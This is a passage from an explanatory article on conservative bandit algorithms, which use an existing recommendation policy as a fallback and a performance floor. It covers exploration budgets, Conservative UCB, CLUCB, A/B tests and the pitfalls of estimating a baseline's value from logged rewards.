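# Baseline policies as a safeguard for learning systems in recommendation and content services

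## What a baseline policy is and why a service falls back on it

A baseline policy is the system that an online service already uses to choose what each visitor sees, such as the products on a shop's front page or the order of stories on a news site. Engineers who want to replace it with a learning algorithm, which improves by trying things on real visitors and recording what happens, can keep the old system available while the new one learns. The service sends visits back to the old system whenever the learner's choices risk losing too much, and the old system's earnings set the minimum for the learner. Much of the research on this arrangement uses the term "conservative bandits".

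Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, explain the problem through a fictional company, Zonlex. Zonlex earns a small amount from every click on its landing page, and traffic is high enough to make this a decent income. The company's best engineers have tuned the page over years. The manager suspects that another arrangement would earn much more and wants an algorithm to find it. But Zonlex needs cash for its daily operations and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. A 30% loss in the first month would break this limit even if later months made up for it.

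A *policy* is a rule that chooses what to show, and Zonlex's present rule is its baseline policy. The *context* is the information about the user and the moment that the rule can use. The *reward* is the number that the service records after each choice, which at Zonlex is the payment for a click. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) takes its examples from music, where the context might be a user's demographics and the reward might be whether the user listens to the recommended song. A policy's *value* is the average reward it would earn if it made all the choices. The *tolerance*, written α, is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the manager will give up while learning, which is 10% at Zonlex.

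The manager has been reading about bandit algorithms, which are named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines can find out what one pays only by playing it, and learns nothing about the others on that turn. Similarly, Zonlex can see whether a visitor clicked on the page shown, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different one. It therefore has to use some visits to try options whose reward is still uncertain, which is called *exploration*. *Regret* is the reward lost by not making the best choices from the start.

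Wu and colleagues simulated a default option with an average reward of 0.5 per round, one alternative with 0.6 and three others with 0.4. If the company always uses the default, its regret is 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, and it never learns that a better option exists. Trying all five options equally often earns 0.46 on average, which is 8% less than the default and so within Zonlex's limit. But if the three weak options come first, earnings over those rounds are only 80% of the default's, and Zonlex breaks its limit before any visitor has seen the better page.

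### Why a learner loses most at the start

Standard bandit algorithms experiment "wildly" in their early rounds, as Wu and colleagues put it, because they have no evidence yet that one option is better than another. The tuned page is better than most of what the algorithm will try.

A simulation in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows how steep the early loss can be. The learner shows the user two items out of 50 and observes only which one the user prefers. Each pair is scored by the better item's chance of beating the best item available. The baseline is an item that 14% of the others surpass, and the learner's running total score may fall at most 5% below the baseline's. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner without any safeguard had the lowest regret of the methods compared. Early on, however, its total fell to 0.839 of the baseline's, and it stayed below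 the permitted 0.95 for roughly the first 100 rounds. Always showing the baseline stayed within the limit but had nearly five times the regret of the learner without a safeguard.

The problem often persists in production even on a busy website, where a hundred rounds pass quickly, because the algorithm does not update after every visit. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this delay at the games platform Roblox, where an algorithm chooses the thumbnail image for each game. The algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random success rate for each item from the range that the data still allow, then shows the item with the highest draw. A new item has no data, so the usual default lets its draw fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 50%, although real success rates are far lower. The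 platform refreshes its data only every two to eight hours, so the new item keeps this overly high estimate until the next refresh, however badly it performs.

In Zhao and colleagues' test case, the best existing item succeeds 9% of the time and the new item 1%. The new item's draw beats the existing item's about nine times in ten, so the new item gets about 9,000 of the 10,000 visits before the next update, and the service loses roughly 730 successes. Over the whole simulation, their proposed correction to the starting assumption produced 763 more successes than the default, which suggests that this one interval accounts for nearly all of the difference.

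Starting a learning system with earlier data shortens its initial phase of poor performance but does not always eliminate it. In *OptiCover*, Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of picking cover photos for Airbnb listings over 18 days: Thompson sampling, which began with eight weeks of earlier traffic and updated daily, and a model that engineers had trained offline. The photos that Thompson sampling picked drew fewer clicks throughout. The gap shrank by about half, so the learner was catching up, but 18 days were too few. Guy and colleagues attribute the shortfall to sparse, noisy rewards and slow feedback. Airbnb put the offline model into production.

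*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this danger with a manager who lets a learning algorithm handle part of the traffic as long as the loss stays under a threshold. The designers may be confident that the algorithm will eventually match the current strategy, but a manager who sees only the first weeks' losses has good reason to switch it off before then. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) warns that a recommender may also lose customers by giving them unsatisfactory recommendations while it explores. The usual formula for regret understates this loss because it treats the number of rounds as fixed, even though a customer who leaves takes part in no more rounds.

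### Why the existing system is the fallback

In principle, any policy of known value could serve as the fallback. Services use their existing policy, partly because it is already running and returning to it requires no new system. Garcelon and colleagues describe the typical baseline as "well-tested and reliable", though often suboptimal.

The company also has a record of the baseline's results. Wu and colleagues first assume that the algorithm knows the baseline's average reward, which they think reasonable where a company has used the baseline for a long time. Kazerouni and colleagues make the same assumption for the same reason. The company can learn a great deal from this record about what the old system shows, but little about anything else. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, simulated a cautious learner that began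 with 20 past observations. It fell back on the baseline in 19% of rounds when those observations covered varied options, and in 92% when they covered only the baseline.

The remaining reason is more commercial than statistical. The old system also loses sales every day by showing the wrong things, but the company has budgeted for those losses and accepts them, so no one has to defend a decision to return to that system. Deb and colleagues note that a new learning system usually replaces or augments a policy whose behaviour people already consider acceptable.

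Some evidence suggests that the old system is also a sensible guess at what works. Rydberg (2026), in *The Real ROI of Experimentation*, reports that about 12% of experiments at Spotify win, and that in 42% the team decides against release after finding a problem in monitoring metrics. Rydberg writes for the company's experimentation product, and the experiments cover all kinds of product changes, few of them learning algorithms. Still, on a service that people have tuned for years, a new idea is more likely to fail than to win.

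### The baseline's two roles

The old system is both a fallback and a standard of comparison. When the learner's next choice looks too risky, the service shows the visitor the old page instead. Zonlex's 10% limit is measured relative to the old system.

A service can have a standard for judging the learner without having a fallback. Kazerouni and colleagues allow the baseline to be either a strategy or simply a value, such as a revenue figure that the company must reach. A manager can use that figure to see that the learner is doing badly, but the service can't show it to a visitor in place of a recommendation. Cheng concludes that without a fallback that is certain to be acceptable, the algorithm must stop altogether once no option passes the test. A service can also have a fallback without a standard. For example, a shop may show its best-sellers whenever its recommender breaks down without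 ever checking what they earn.

Serving as a fallback and serving as a standard of comparison also have different requirements. A fallback has to work today, with items that are in stock and software that someone still maintains. A standard requires a trustworthy figure for what the old page earns. That figure is harder to get than it looks, because the service can only estimate what the old page would have earned on visits that the learner handled.

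When one system does both jobs, each job supports the other. Suppose the old page earns 100 a day and the minimum is 90. Each day on the old page then adds 10 to the amount the learner may later lose, and algorithms of this kind build up that allowance and use it. Other designs blend the old system with the new instead of switching between them. *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits* (Soboleva, Pudovikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that uses click estimates from the existing model at Avito, a classified-ads company, to limit a bandit's exploration and protect short-term profit.

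"Baseline" has an unrelated meaning in policy-gradient methods, a family of training techniques. There, it is a quantity the algorithm subtracts from the reward to make its estimates less noisy.

### What "safe" means here

Papers on this subject call such algorithms safe, in a weaker sense than a newcomer might expect. Kazerouni and colleagues call a learned policy safe when it is guaranteed to do no worse than a baseline. During learning, they impose a looser condition, which is that the learner's total expected reward must stay above a fixed percentage of the baseline's at every moment, with high probability. "Safe" therefore means that the reward is not far below what the old system would have earned. A learner that cost Zonlex 9% of its revenue every month forever would satisfy the condition, although a good algorithm would also keep its regret low and so do better.

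"Safe" has other meanings elsewhere in machine learning. In *SafeAdapt* (2026), the designer marks certain situations as unsafe, and a safe policy never takes an action that leads into them. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), safety concerns a rate of harm relative to a reference policy, which is a separate quantity from average reward.

Neither idea is part of the comparison with the baseline. If the reward is clicks, a choice that gets enough clicks passes, whether or not it helps the visitor. Airbnb, for example, uses a separate check to reject attractive photos that misrepresent the property.

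### The simpler alternative: an A/B test

The A/B test is the standard way for internet companies to try out a change. The company randomly assigns visitors to two groups, shows one group the existing version and the other the new one, and compares the average results. Netflix tests nearly all proposed product changes this way, including new recommendation algorithms.

Zonlex could test a new page on 10% of its traffic. Even if the page earned nothing, the company would lose 10% of its revenue, which is exactly the limit, so it needs no confidence bounds or clever algorithm. The test is useful even when the new version loses. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that about 64% of experiments yield enough valid information for a product decision, many times the share that win.

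The main drawback of testing is the time it takes. At Airbnb, Guy and colleagues compared new cover photos with the ones hosts had chosen, and needed three weeks and about 10 million visitors to measure a 1.5% rise in clicks on the home page. A six-week test on about a million search users found 0.35% more people booking, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.69%, which barely excludes no effect. Wu and colleagues note that finding the best option generally takes very long when the runner-up is nearly as good. A service can stop sooner, but it then gives up the possible improvement, and deciding when to stop is itself difficult.

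A small test can also expose more traffic to a worse version than a large one does. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, studied how LinkedIn released new features, typically in four steps of about six days each, so that a release took almost a month. They consider a change that lowers revenue by 1%. Two days are enough to detect the loss if 50% of traffic sees the change, but two weeks are not enough at 10%. The small test therefore exposes the equivalent of 1.4 days' full traffic to the worse version, compared with one day's for the large test. If a share *q* of visitors sees the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is about 11 at 10% and 4 at 50%, so for the same total number of visitors the variance is 2.8 times as high at 10%.

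Zonlex cannot simply move to an even split, because a page only 20% worse than the old one would use up the whole allowance. The company can start small and widen the test once the new page looks harmless to revenue, as Xu and colleagues advise.

Companies also lose out through how they read the results. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, object that conventional significance testing doesn't account for the size of an effect or for opportunity cost. A page that is probably much better can fail the test for lack of data, while a page that is certainly slightly better passes. With a fixed split, nine out of ten Zonlex visitors also keep seeing the old page while evidence for the new one accumulates. A bandit algorithm would shift traffic as the evidence came in, and could compare dozens of pages at once, or different pages for different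 visitors.

The A/B test is probably the better choice when there are only two or three candidate pages and no hurry. It also relies on the baseline, with the control group as the standard and the old version as the fallback. The control group shows what the old page earns now, on the same days and with the same kind of visitors. A learner that receives all the traffic may have only the old page's past earnings for comparison.

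## How past rewards give the baseline its value

To set a standard from the old page's past rewards, a service first averages them. It adds up the rewards in its logged data, which records past contexts, choices and rewards, and divides by the number of visits. If 50,000 of the last million visits to Zonlex's page led to a click, the page's estimated value is 0.05 clicks per visit, or a click rate of 5%.

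Another million visits would give a slightly different estimate of the baseline's value, even if the page had not changed. The standard error measures this variation and equals the standard deviation of the individual rewards divided by the square root of the number of visits. For a reward of either 1 or 0, this is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the click rate and *n* is the number of visits. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true rate in about 95% of samples.

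With a 5% click rate and a million visits, the interval runs from 4.96% to 5.04%, so Zonlex knows the rate to within about 0.9% of its value. With ten thousand visits, it runs from 4.57% to 5.43%, or about 8.5% of the rate in either direction. That is too wide for a manager who wants to rule out a loss of more than 5%, because the uncertainty about the old page is larger than that loss. Zonlex needs about 29,000 visits to reduce the uncertainty to 5% of the rate, and about 730,000 to reduce it to 1%.

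Estimating a rate precisely takes much more traffic when rewards are rare, because the relative error depends mainly on the number of clicks, not visits. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) published a week of logs from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop, in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. A Thompson sampling algorithm there had a click rate of 0.50%, give or take 0.004 percentage points, over 12.2 million impressions (times an item was shown to a user). The relative error is 0.8%, about the same as Zonlex's, but it took twelve times the traffic. A rule that picked items at random had a click rate of 0.35% over 1.4 million impressions, with a relative error of about 3%.

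### Repeat visitors

The formula assumes each visit is independent. On a real website, the same people come back, and some of them click far more than others. A thousand visits from a hundred people therefore provide less information than a thousand visits from a thousand people.

Dubarry (2015), in *Confidence intervals for AB-test*, measured the effect by simulating 500 A/B tests on public search logs with a million users, 4.3 million displays and a click rate of 4.4%. Both groups received the same system, so the true difference was zero, and a 95% interval should have contained zero in about 95% of the tests. Intervals that treated every display as independent contained it in only 59%, while those that treated every user as independent came close to 95%. The number of clicks varied about twice as much as the simple formula implied. If Zonlex's visitors behaved in the same way, a million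 visits would estimate the click rate only to within about 1.7%, the same precision as 250,000 independent visits.

Going further back in the logs improves the estimate of the baseline's value less than expected. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) examines click rates for ads, search and the news feed at Facebook, and finds that error estimates that treat observations as independent become less accurate over time. The likely reason is that longer logs contain more visits from the same people.

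The service can correct this by measuring how much the results vary between users. One method, the bootstrap, draws many random samples of users, in which some users appear more than once and others not at all. The service recalculates the average for each sample and measures how widely the averages spread. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) tests a version of this on the average cost of a click in 234 countries. A thousand resamplings gave results close to those of an exact per-user calculation that took too much computation for routine use. The formula that treated clicks as independent gave error estimates that were far too small.

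### Treating the value as a known number

Much of the theory leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline's average reward. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues takes this average as an input. It keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound for every other option, but sets both of the baseline's bounds to that average, as if the standard error were zero. For a single average this is a mild simplification, since a busy service with years of logs can make the sampling error much smaller than its tolerance.

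Kazerouni and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that their algorithm knows the expected reward of the baseline's choice in every round, whatever the context. They justify this, too, by the company's large store of data from its own strategy. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same argument to a setting in which each choice also affects the situations that follow. Its algorithm must know the baseline's long-run average reward and how much each starting situation adds to or subtracts from the total. The argument seems weaker here, because some situations will be rare even in long logs.

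Kazerouni and colleagues also explain why the baseline's data are little help in predicting the rewards of other choices. Their model predicts a choice's reward by weighting each of its features, and the baseline's logs may determine those weights only in a "limited subspace". Suppose a shop has always put discounted shoes at the top of its page. Its logs record precisely how well discounted shoes sell, but they can't separate the effect of the discount from the appeal of shoes. However many of these logs the shop collects, it can't use them to predict the sales of full-price shoes or discounted coats. In Cheng's simulation, every option had five features and the baseline used only one of them, so the baseline's history, however long, held no information about the other four.

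An algorithm does not have to know the baseline's reward in advance, and Kazerouni and colleagues give a version of theirs that learns it while running. A service can also use a rule that needs no estimate of that reward. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) describe a common industry practice for keeping at least 95% of the current system's performance, which is to give that system 95% of the traffic and choose at random for the rest. If rewards cannot be negative, the service keeps at least 95% of the baseline's reward, whatever that reward is, even if the random choices earn nothing. The drawback is that the rule limits exploration as if every alternative earned nothing. Where past experiments provide a confidence interval for each option's reward, Zhu and Kveton use the intervals to allow more exploration under the same performance requirement.

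### An average or a value for each context

A policy's value is its average reward across contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. If two-thirds of Zonlex's visitors use phones and click 3% of the time, and the rest use computers and click 9% of the time, the average click rate is 5%, though neither group clicks at that rate.

The difference matters when the learner's visitors are not a typical mix. Suppose 900 of its first 1,000 visitors use phones. The old page would have received 36 clicks from all 1,000, so with a tolerance of 10% the learner needs at least 32.4. A minimum based on the overall average would be 45, and a learner with 40 clicks would fail even though it beat the old page. If 900 of the visitors use computers instead, the old page would have received 84 clicks, but the minimum is still 45. A learner with 46 clicks would pass with 45% fewer clicks than the old page would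 have received.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm ignores context and needs only the baseline's average reward. Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm needs the baseline's value in each context, because at every round it compares the learner's total with what the baseline would have earned on the same visits. The two standards converge over a long period as the mix of visitors evens out, but the limit applies from the first visit. The average is enough for a one-off decision about replacing the baseline, provided that future visitors resemble past ones.

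Values for each context are harder to estimate. If a service divides a million visits evenly among 100 kinds of visitor, each kind has only 10,000 visits, and at a 5% click rate the error is back to 8.5%. Real contexts are often more specific. ZOZOTOWN's logs include each user's age, gender and past clicks, and few users match on all of these. In practice the service has to fit a model that predicts the reward from the context, and the model may have errors that the standard error doesn't measure. Saito and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from the data how large these errors are. Errors that vary at random between kinds of visitor mostly cancel when the algorithm adds up thousands of visits. But if the model consistently overestimates the reward from phone users, and most visitors use phones, the error stays in the total.

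### What the service counts as a reward

More traffic reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a reward that the service has defined or recorded badly. Microsoft's Personalizer, a cloud service that chose content for other companies' websites and apps, had settings for several of the choices involved in defining and recording rewards. It also reported the baseline's average reward separately. Microsoft scheduled the service for retirement on 1 October 2026, but its documentation is still a good guide to these choices.

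Microsoft's *Configure the Personalizer learning behavior* explains that the customer's own application calculates the reward and sends it to Personalizer as a number from 0 to 1. A shop might send 1 for any click, or 0.2 for a click and 1 for a purchase, and the old page would have a different value in each case. Microsoft advises customers to try several reward definitions offline and look for side effects. The value also depends on whether clicks are counted per display or per user. The logs that Dubarry used contain 4.4 clicks per hundred displays and 0.19 clicks per user. A new design that leads people to view more pages could lower the first figure and raise the second.

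The service must also decide how long to wait for a reward. A click comes within seconds, but a customer may think about a sofa for a week before buying it. Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop* describes a "reward wait time", which starts when Personalizer makes its choice. Personalizer logs any reward that arrives after this time ends but does not learn from it. Microsoft's *Personalizer Client v1.1-preview.2* gives the permitted range as five seconds to two days, so Personalizer would not learn from a sofa purchase made a week later.

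If the service waits only a short time for purchases after each visit, it records too low a value for every policy. This does little harm if it treats all policies alike, but the comparison is unfair when the baseline's value comes from old logs, where all the late purchases have arrived, and the learner's comes from a live feed. Suppose both produce purchases on 5% of visits, and a fifth of those purchases come after the wait has ended. The learner then appears to produce purchases on 4% of visits, which is 20% less than the baseline, and it breaks a rule that allows a shortfall of at most 10%, although it is just as good. Even with equal waits, the cut-off favours a baseline that shows cheap items over a learner that tries expensive ones, if people take longer to decide on expensive items.

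If no reward arrives in time, Personalizer records a default reward, which is usually zero. Zero makes sense when a missing reward means that the visitor didn't click. It is less suitable when the application failed to report a click, because the service then records that click as no click. The visitor may also never have seen the item, for example because the app requested it in advance for a part of the screen that the visitor never reached. Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology* calls such cases "inactive events", and the application can discard them. If a fifth of a page's recommendations go unseen and the service records them as zeros, a click rate of 5% among the recommendations that visitors saw becomes 4% overall.

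Personalizer accepts any default reward from −1 to 1, but a percentage limit can fail when the default is not zero. Suppose a page must score at least 95% of the baseline's average reward, and 4% of the baseline's visits bring a reward of 1. If the service records 0.5 for all the others, the baseline averages 0.52 and the minimum is 0.494. A page that nobody clicks on would score 0.5 and pass. If the default is −0.1, the baseline averages −0.056 and the minimum is about −0.053, so the baseline itself would fail. A percentage limit makes sense only if a reward of zero means that the service earned nothing.

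When a visit brings several rewards, Personalizer can add them up or keep only the earliest. Keeping the earliest guards against duplicate reports. If a customer changes this setting, the reward wait time, or the default reward, Personalizer resets its model and retrains it on the last two days of data. The customer should also recalculate the baseline's average, because the old one was based on rewards calculated under the previous settings.

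The average also depends on which visits the service includes. ZOZOTOWN ran its random rule in three campaigns during the same week, and the click rate was 0.35% in the campaign that covered all items, 0.48% in the women's and 0.51% in the men's. The men's and women's rates are close, but both exceed the all-items rate by far more than sampling error could explain. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026) found that click rates in these logs changed even within the week, so the choice of period matters too. If a service follows the practice Zhu and Kveton describe, 5% of its logged visits went to random choices. At ZOZOTOWN's rates of 0.50% for the current system and 0.35% for random choices, including those visits would understate the current system's value by 1.5%. The service can avoid this by averaging only the visits that the current system handled.

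### From the average to a threshold

Once the service has its average, it can set a minimum value for new policies. In a simulation of film recommendations, *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* sets this threshold at 95% of the average logged reward. A new policy counts as safe if its value exceeds the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For Zonlex's 5% click rate, the threshold is 4.75%.

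The method requires a lower confidence bound on a new policy's value, estimated from logged data, to exceed the threshold. The bound allows for uncertainty about the new policy, but the method treats the threshold as exact even though it comes from an average with its own error. The table shows what a threshold of 4.75% means if the old page's true click rate is at either end of its 95% interval, assuming independent visits.

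| Logged visits | True click rate of the old page | If the true rate is at the top | If the true rate is at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.57% to 5.43% | A policy 12.5% worse can pass | A policy must be 3.9% better to pass |
| 100,000 | 4.86% to 5.14% | A policy 7.5% worse can pass | A policy up to 2.4% worse can pass |
| 1,000,000 | 4.96% to 5.04% | A policy 5.8% worse can pass | A policy up to 4.2% worse can pass |

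Underestimating the old page's value lets the service accept larger losses than the manager agreed to, while overestimating it makes the service reject good policies. With only 10,000 visits, the service might reject an exact copy of the old page. Recording errors cause the same problems however much traffic there is. If the baseline's logs omit a fifth of its clicks, the threshold falls to 3.8%, and a policy with fully recorded clicks can pass while earning 24% less than the old page.

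The failure probability δ does not cover error in the baseline's estimated value. In Wu and colleagues' algorithm, for example, δ applies only to the bounds on the other options. The error repeats at every visit, so it does not average out. If an online algorithm with a 5% tolerance takes the old page's click rate to be 4.57% when it is really 5%, the minimum total it must meet after a million visits is about 4,100 clicks too low.

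A cautious manager could base the threshold on the top of the interval, which protects revenue but makes the test very hard to pass. With 10,000 visits, the threshold would be 95% of 5.43%, or 5.16%. The old page's lower bound is 4.57%, so even the old page would fail the test until Zonlex had about 111,000 visits. An algorithm can exempt the old page, but a new page that differs only slightly from it would have the same difficulty.

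Cheng traces the problem to counting the same error twice. If two pages are nearly identical, an estimate that is too high for one is probably too high for the other, so the error largely cancels when the algorithm bounds the difference between their rewards. In Cheng's simulation, which also used a 5% tolerance, the learner fell back on the baseline in only 19% of rounds when it bounded this difference, compared with 88% when it had the same varied past observations but bounded the two rewards separately.

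## How an online learner explores without falling far below the baseline

Once a service has a figure for what its old page earns, it can run a learner on live traffic and check before each visit whether the learner can afford an experiment. The usual limit applies to running totals: at every moment, the learner's total expected reward must be at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned by then. Wu and colleagues study the case where each option has the same average reward for all visitors. Their limit is

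μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(*t*) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × *t*, for every round *t*,

where μ(*s*) is the average reward of the option that the visitor saw in round *s*, and μ₀ is the baseline's average reward.

The limit uses expected rewards because the rewards a service receives also depend on luck. If the old page averages one click for every two visits, it has about a 14% chance of getting fewer than 45 clicks from 100 visits. With a tolerance of 10%, it could therefore break a limit on actual clicks without any experiment. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards received, with health care and investment as examples. Its default gives a fixed reward that the learner knows, so returning to it carries no risk.

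A percentage limit lets the permitted loss grow as long as the learner runs. With an average reward of 0.5 and a tolerance of 10%, the learner may be 500 behind the baseline after 10,000 rounds and 50,000 behind after a million. The algorithm in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the expected total loss to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. That logarithm is about 50% larger after a million rounds than after 10,000. This result requires the baseline's own choices to cover all the options, so that baseline rounds also provide data for learning.

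### Saving up for experiments

The *exploration budget* is the amount by which the learner's total expected reward exceeds the required minimum. The learner meets this minimum as long as the budget never falls below zero.

Wu and colleagues' simulated default has an average reward of 0.5. With a tolerance of 10%, the minimum rises by 0.45 per round, so each round on the default adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested option might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.45, so the learner needs nine default rounds for each trial. In general, the number is (1 − α)/α for a tolerance of α, which is 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. The baseline's average reward cancels out, so a page with a click rate of 5% also needs nine default rounds at a tolerance of 10%.

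Most trials use up less of the budget than this. The weak options in the simulation average 0.4, so showing one uses up only 0.05, which a single default round restores. The better option averages 0.6 and adds 0.15, three times as much as the default. But the learner isn't given these averages and can rely only on what its data support.

### BudgetFirst and Conservative UCB

The simplest way to keep to the limit is to run the baseline first, building up a reserve of reward, and experiment later. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst and treat it as the naive solution. It builds on UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm that adds a margin to each option's average reward so far and shows the option with the highest total. The margin is large for options with little data, so UCB keeps trying an uncertain option until it has enough data to rule it out.

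UCB's total regret over *n* rounds has a known upper limit that holds with high probability. BudgetFirst shows only the default until the budget reaches that limit, then gives all the traffic to UCB. It never checks the budget again, because regret within the limit cannot exceed the budget.

BudgetFirst takes a very long time to save enough to cover UCB's possible regret. The limit on that regret is of the order of √(*Kn* log(log(*n*)/δ)), where *K* is the number of alternatives to the default and *n* is the number of rounds. The simulation has four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and a δ of 1 in 10,000, which gives about 680 if the constant factor is 1. If it saves 0.05 per round, BudgetFirst would need about 13,500 default rounds, more than the whole run. The service must also know the number of rounds in advance.

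Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, spends its budget as it goes along. In each round it takes four steps:

1. It calculates an upper and a lower confidence bound for the average reward of each alternative. The lower bound is never below zero, because average rewards cannot be negative.
2. It picks the option with the highest upper bound as its candidate, as UCB would.
3. It works out the lowest plausible budget after showing the candidate. For this it adds up the lower bounds of everything it has shown so far and of the candidate, and subtracts the required minimum. The default counts at its known average.
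4. If the result is zero or more, it shows the candidate. Otherwise it shows the default.

With a default of 0.5 and a tolerance of 10%, every alternative starts with a lower bound of zero. In the first round, the lowest plausible budget if the algorithm tries an alternative is −0.45, so it shows the visitor the default, and it does the same for the next eight visitors. By the tenth round the default has earned 4.5, exactly the minimum for ten rounds, so the algorithm tries an alternative. While all the lower bounds remain at zero, it can experiment in only one round out of ten, the same share as an A/B test on 10% of Zonlex's traffic.

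This phase can be long. In the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two formulas, the margin after *s* trials of an option is √(2 log(*Ks*³/δ)/*s*). With four alternatives and a δ of 5%, that is 0.60 after 100 trials. An option that averages 0.6 thus needs about 100 trials, spread over at least 1,000 rounds, before the algorithm's lower estimate of its reward rises above zero. The formula allows for noisier rewards than clicks, and the other formula gives narrower margins in practice.

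After that, experiments use less of the budget. If an option's lower bound reaches 0.3, showing it reduces the budget by at most 0.15, which three default rounds restore. Once the lower bound passes 0.45, showing the option adds to the budget. The algorithm also revalues its earlier choices using its latest bounds, so good results later on can restore budget it had deducted.

### The price of caution

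Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB keeps to the limit in every round and has a regret of

O(√(*nKL*) + *KL*/(αμ₀)).

The O means "at most a constant multiple of". *n* is the number of rounds and *K* is the number of alternatives. *L* comes from the confidence margins and grows only with the logarithms of *n*, *K* and 1/δ. Each default round adds αμ₀ to the budget (0.05 in the example).

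Ordinary UCB also has a regret of order √(*nKL*), so *KL*/(αμ₀) is the extra regret from keeping to the limit. Halving the tolerance doubles this extra regret. A hundred times as many rounds makes √(*nKL*) more than ten times as large but increases the extra regret only through *L*, so over a long enough run the extra regret becomes a small part of the total. But BudgetFirst's regret can be of the order of 1/(αμ₀) times UCB's, or 20 times in this example, however long it runs.

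If both regret terms have a constant of 1 and δ is 5%, the term added by the baseline constraint is the larger one until about 127,000 rounds in the example, which a busy website reaches quickly. With a click rate of 5% instead of 50%, αμ₀ is only 0.005, and that term stays larger until about 17 million rounds. Confidence bounds designed for rare clicks would be narrower and would shorten this period.

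The regret added by the baseline constraint also depends on the options. Under Wu and colleagues' more detailed formula, it is lower when the default is nearly the best option and most alternatives are clearly worse. The algorithm then discards the bad alternatives after a few trials, and the rounds it spends on the default to offset those trials cause little regret.

Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the price? Wu and colleagues prove that none can avoid it altogether. They consider any algorithm that keeps its expected total above the minimum whatever the alternatives earn. For every such algorithm, there is some set of alternatives that makes its expected regret at least

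max{*K*/((16e + 8)αμ₀), √(*Kn*)/√(16e + 8)},

where e is about 2.718. Apart from constants and powers of *L*, this matches what Conservative UCB achieves, so in the worst case the price must grow in proportion to *K*/(αμ₀). The result concerns how the price grows and says little about its size. In the example, *K*/((16e + 8)αμ₀) is only about 1.6, the regret of 16 default rounds.

The result holds even if the algorithm knows the default's reward, and even if the limit applies only to the final total. In the worst case, then, requiring the limit to hold every day leads to regret of about the same order as checking it only at the end. The regret differs more in typical cases. Wu and colleagues simulated Unbalanced MOSS, which has to meet the limit only in the last round. It had much lower regret than Conservative UCB because it could explore early, but it broke the limit in the early rounds.

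That simulation used the five options from the opening example, and each result was an average of about 4,000 runs. Wu and colleagues first kept each run at 10,000 rounds and varied the tolerance from 0 to 100%. The gap between Conservative UCB's regret and ordinary UCB's widened as the tolerance approached zero. They then fixed the tolerance at 10% and varied the number of rounds. On long runs, Conservative UCB did nearly as well as UCB.

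### Personalised choices

Conservative UCB learns a single average for each option, so a shop can't use it to tailor products to each visitor. Kazerouni and colleagues adapt the idea to personalised choices in an algorithm called conservative linear UCB (CLUCB). It predicts the reward of each choice as a weighted sum of *d* numerical features, which can combine facts about the item and the visitor. The algorithm has to learn the weights, which are the same for every visit.

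CLUCB first estimates the weights from the results of its own experiments, using least squares with a small correction that pulls the estimate towards zero. It then draws a *confidence set* around the estimate, which contains all the weights that are still plausible. If θ̂ is the estimate, the set contains every θ for which

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ*V*(θ − θ̂) ≤ β².

The matrix *V* records which features the algorithm has tried and how often. The confidence set is narrower in directions with more data. Its overall size, β, grows with the noise in the rewards, the number of features and the certainty the service requires.

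For each visit, CLUCB searches its confidence set of plausible weights for the choice that could earn the most. Before showing this optimistic choice, it searches the set again for the weights that would make the total reward from all its own choices, including the new one, as low as possible. It then adds the known rewards from the visits it left to the baseline. If this worst-case total is at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned on all the visits, the visitor sees the optimistic choice. Otherwise, the visitor sees the baseline's choice.

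Suppose the old page has handled 900 of the first 1,000 visits, with 45 expected clicks. It would have earned another 5 on the 100 visits the learner handled. The next visitor uses a phone, and the old page would earn 0.03 clicks from the visit, bringing its total to 50.03. With a tolerance of 10%, the minimum is 90% of that, or about 45.03. The old page has already supplied 45, so the learner can go ahead if its 100 earlier choices and this one would together earn at least 0.03 clicks in the worst case.

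The worst case uses a single set of weights for the whole record. This is less pessimistic than adding up a separate worst case for each choice, because weights that make one choice look bad may make another look good.

#### Why the returns to the baseline come to an end

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that CLUCB returns to the baseline only a finite number of times, however long it runs. They consider the last round in which it does so. The check failed in that round, so the possible shortfall of the learner's own choices was greater than α times the baseline's total.

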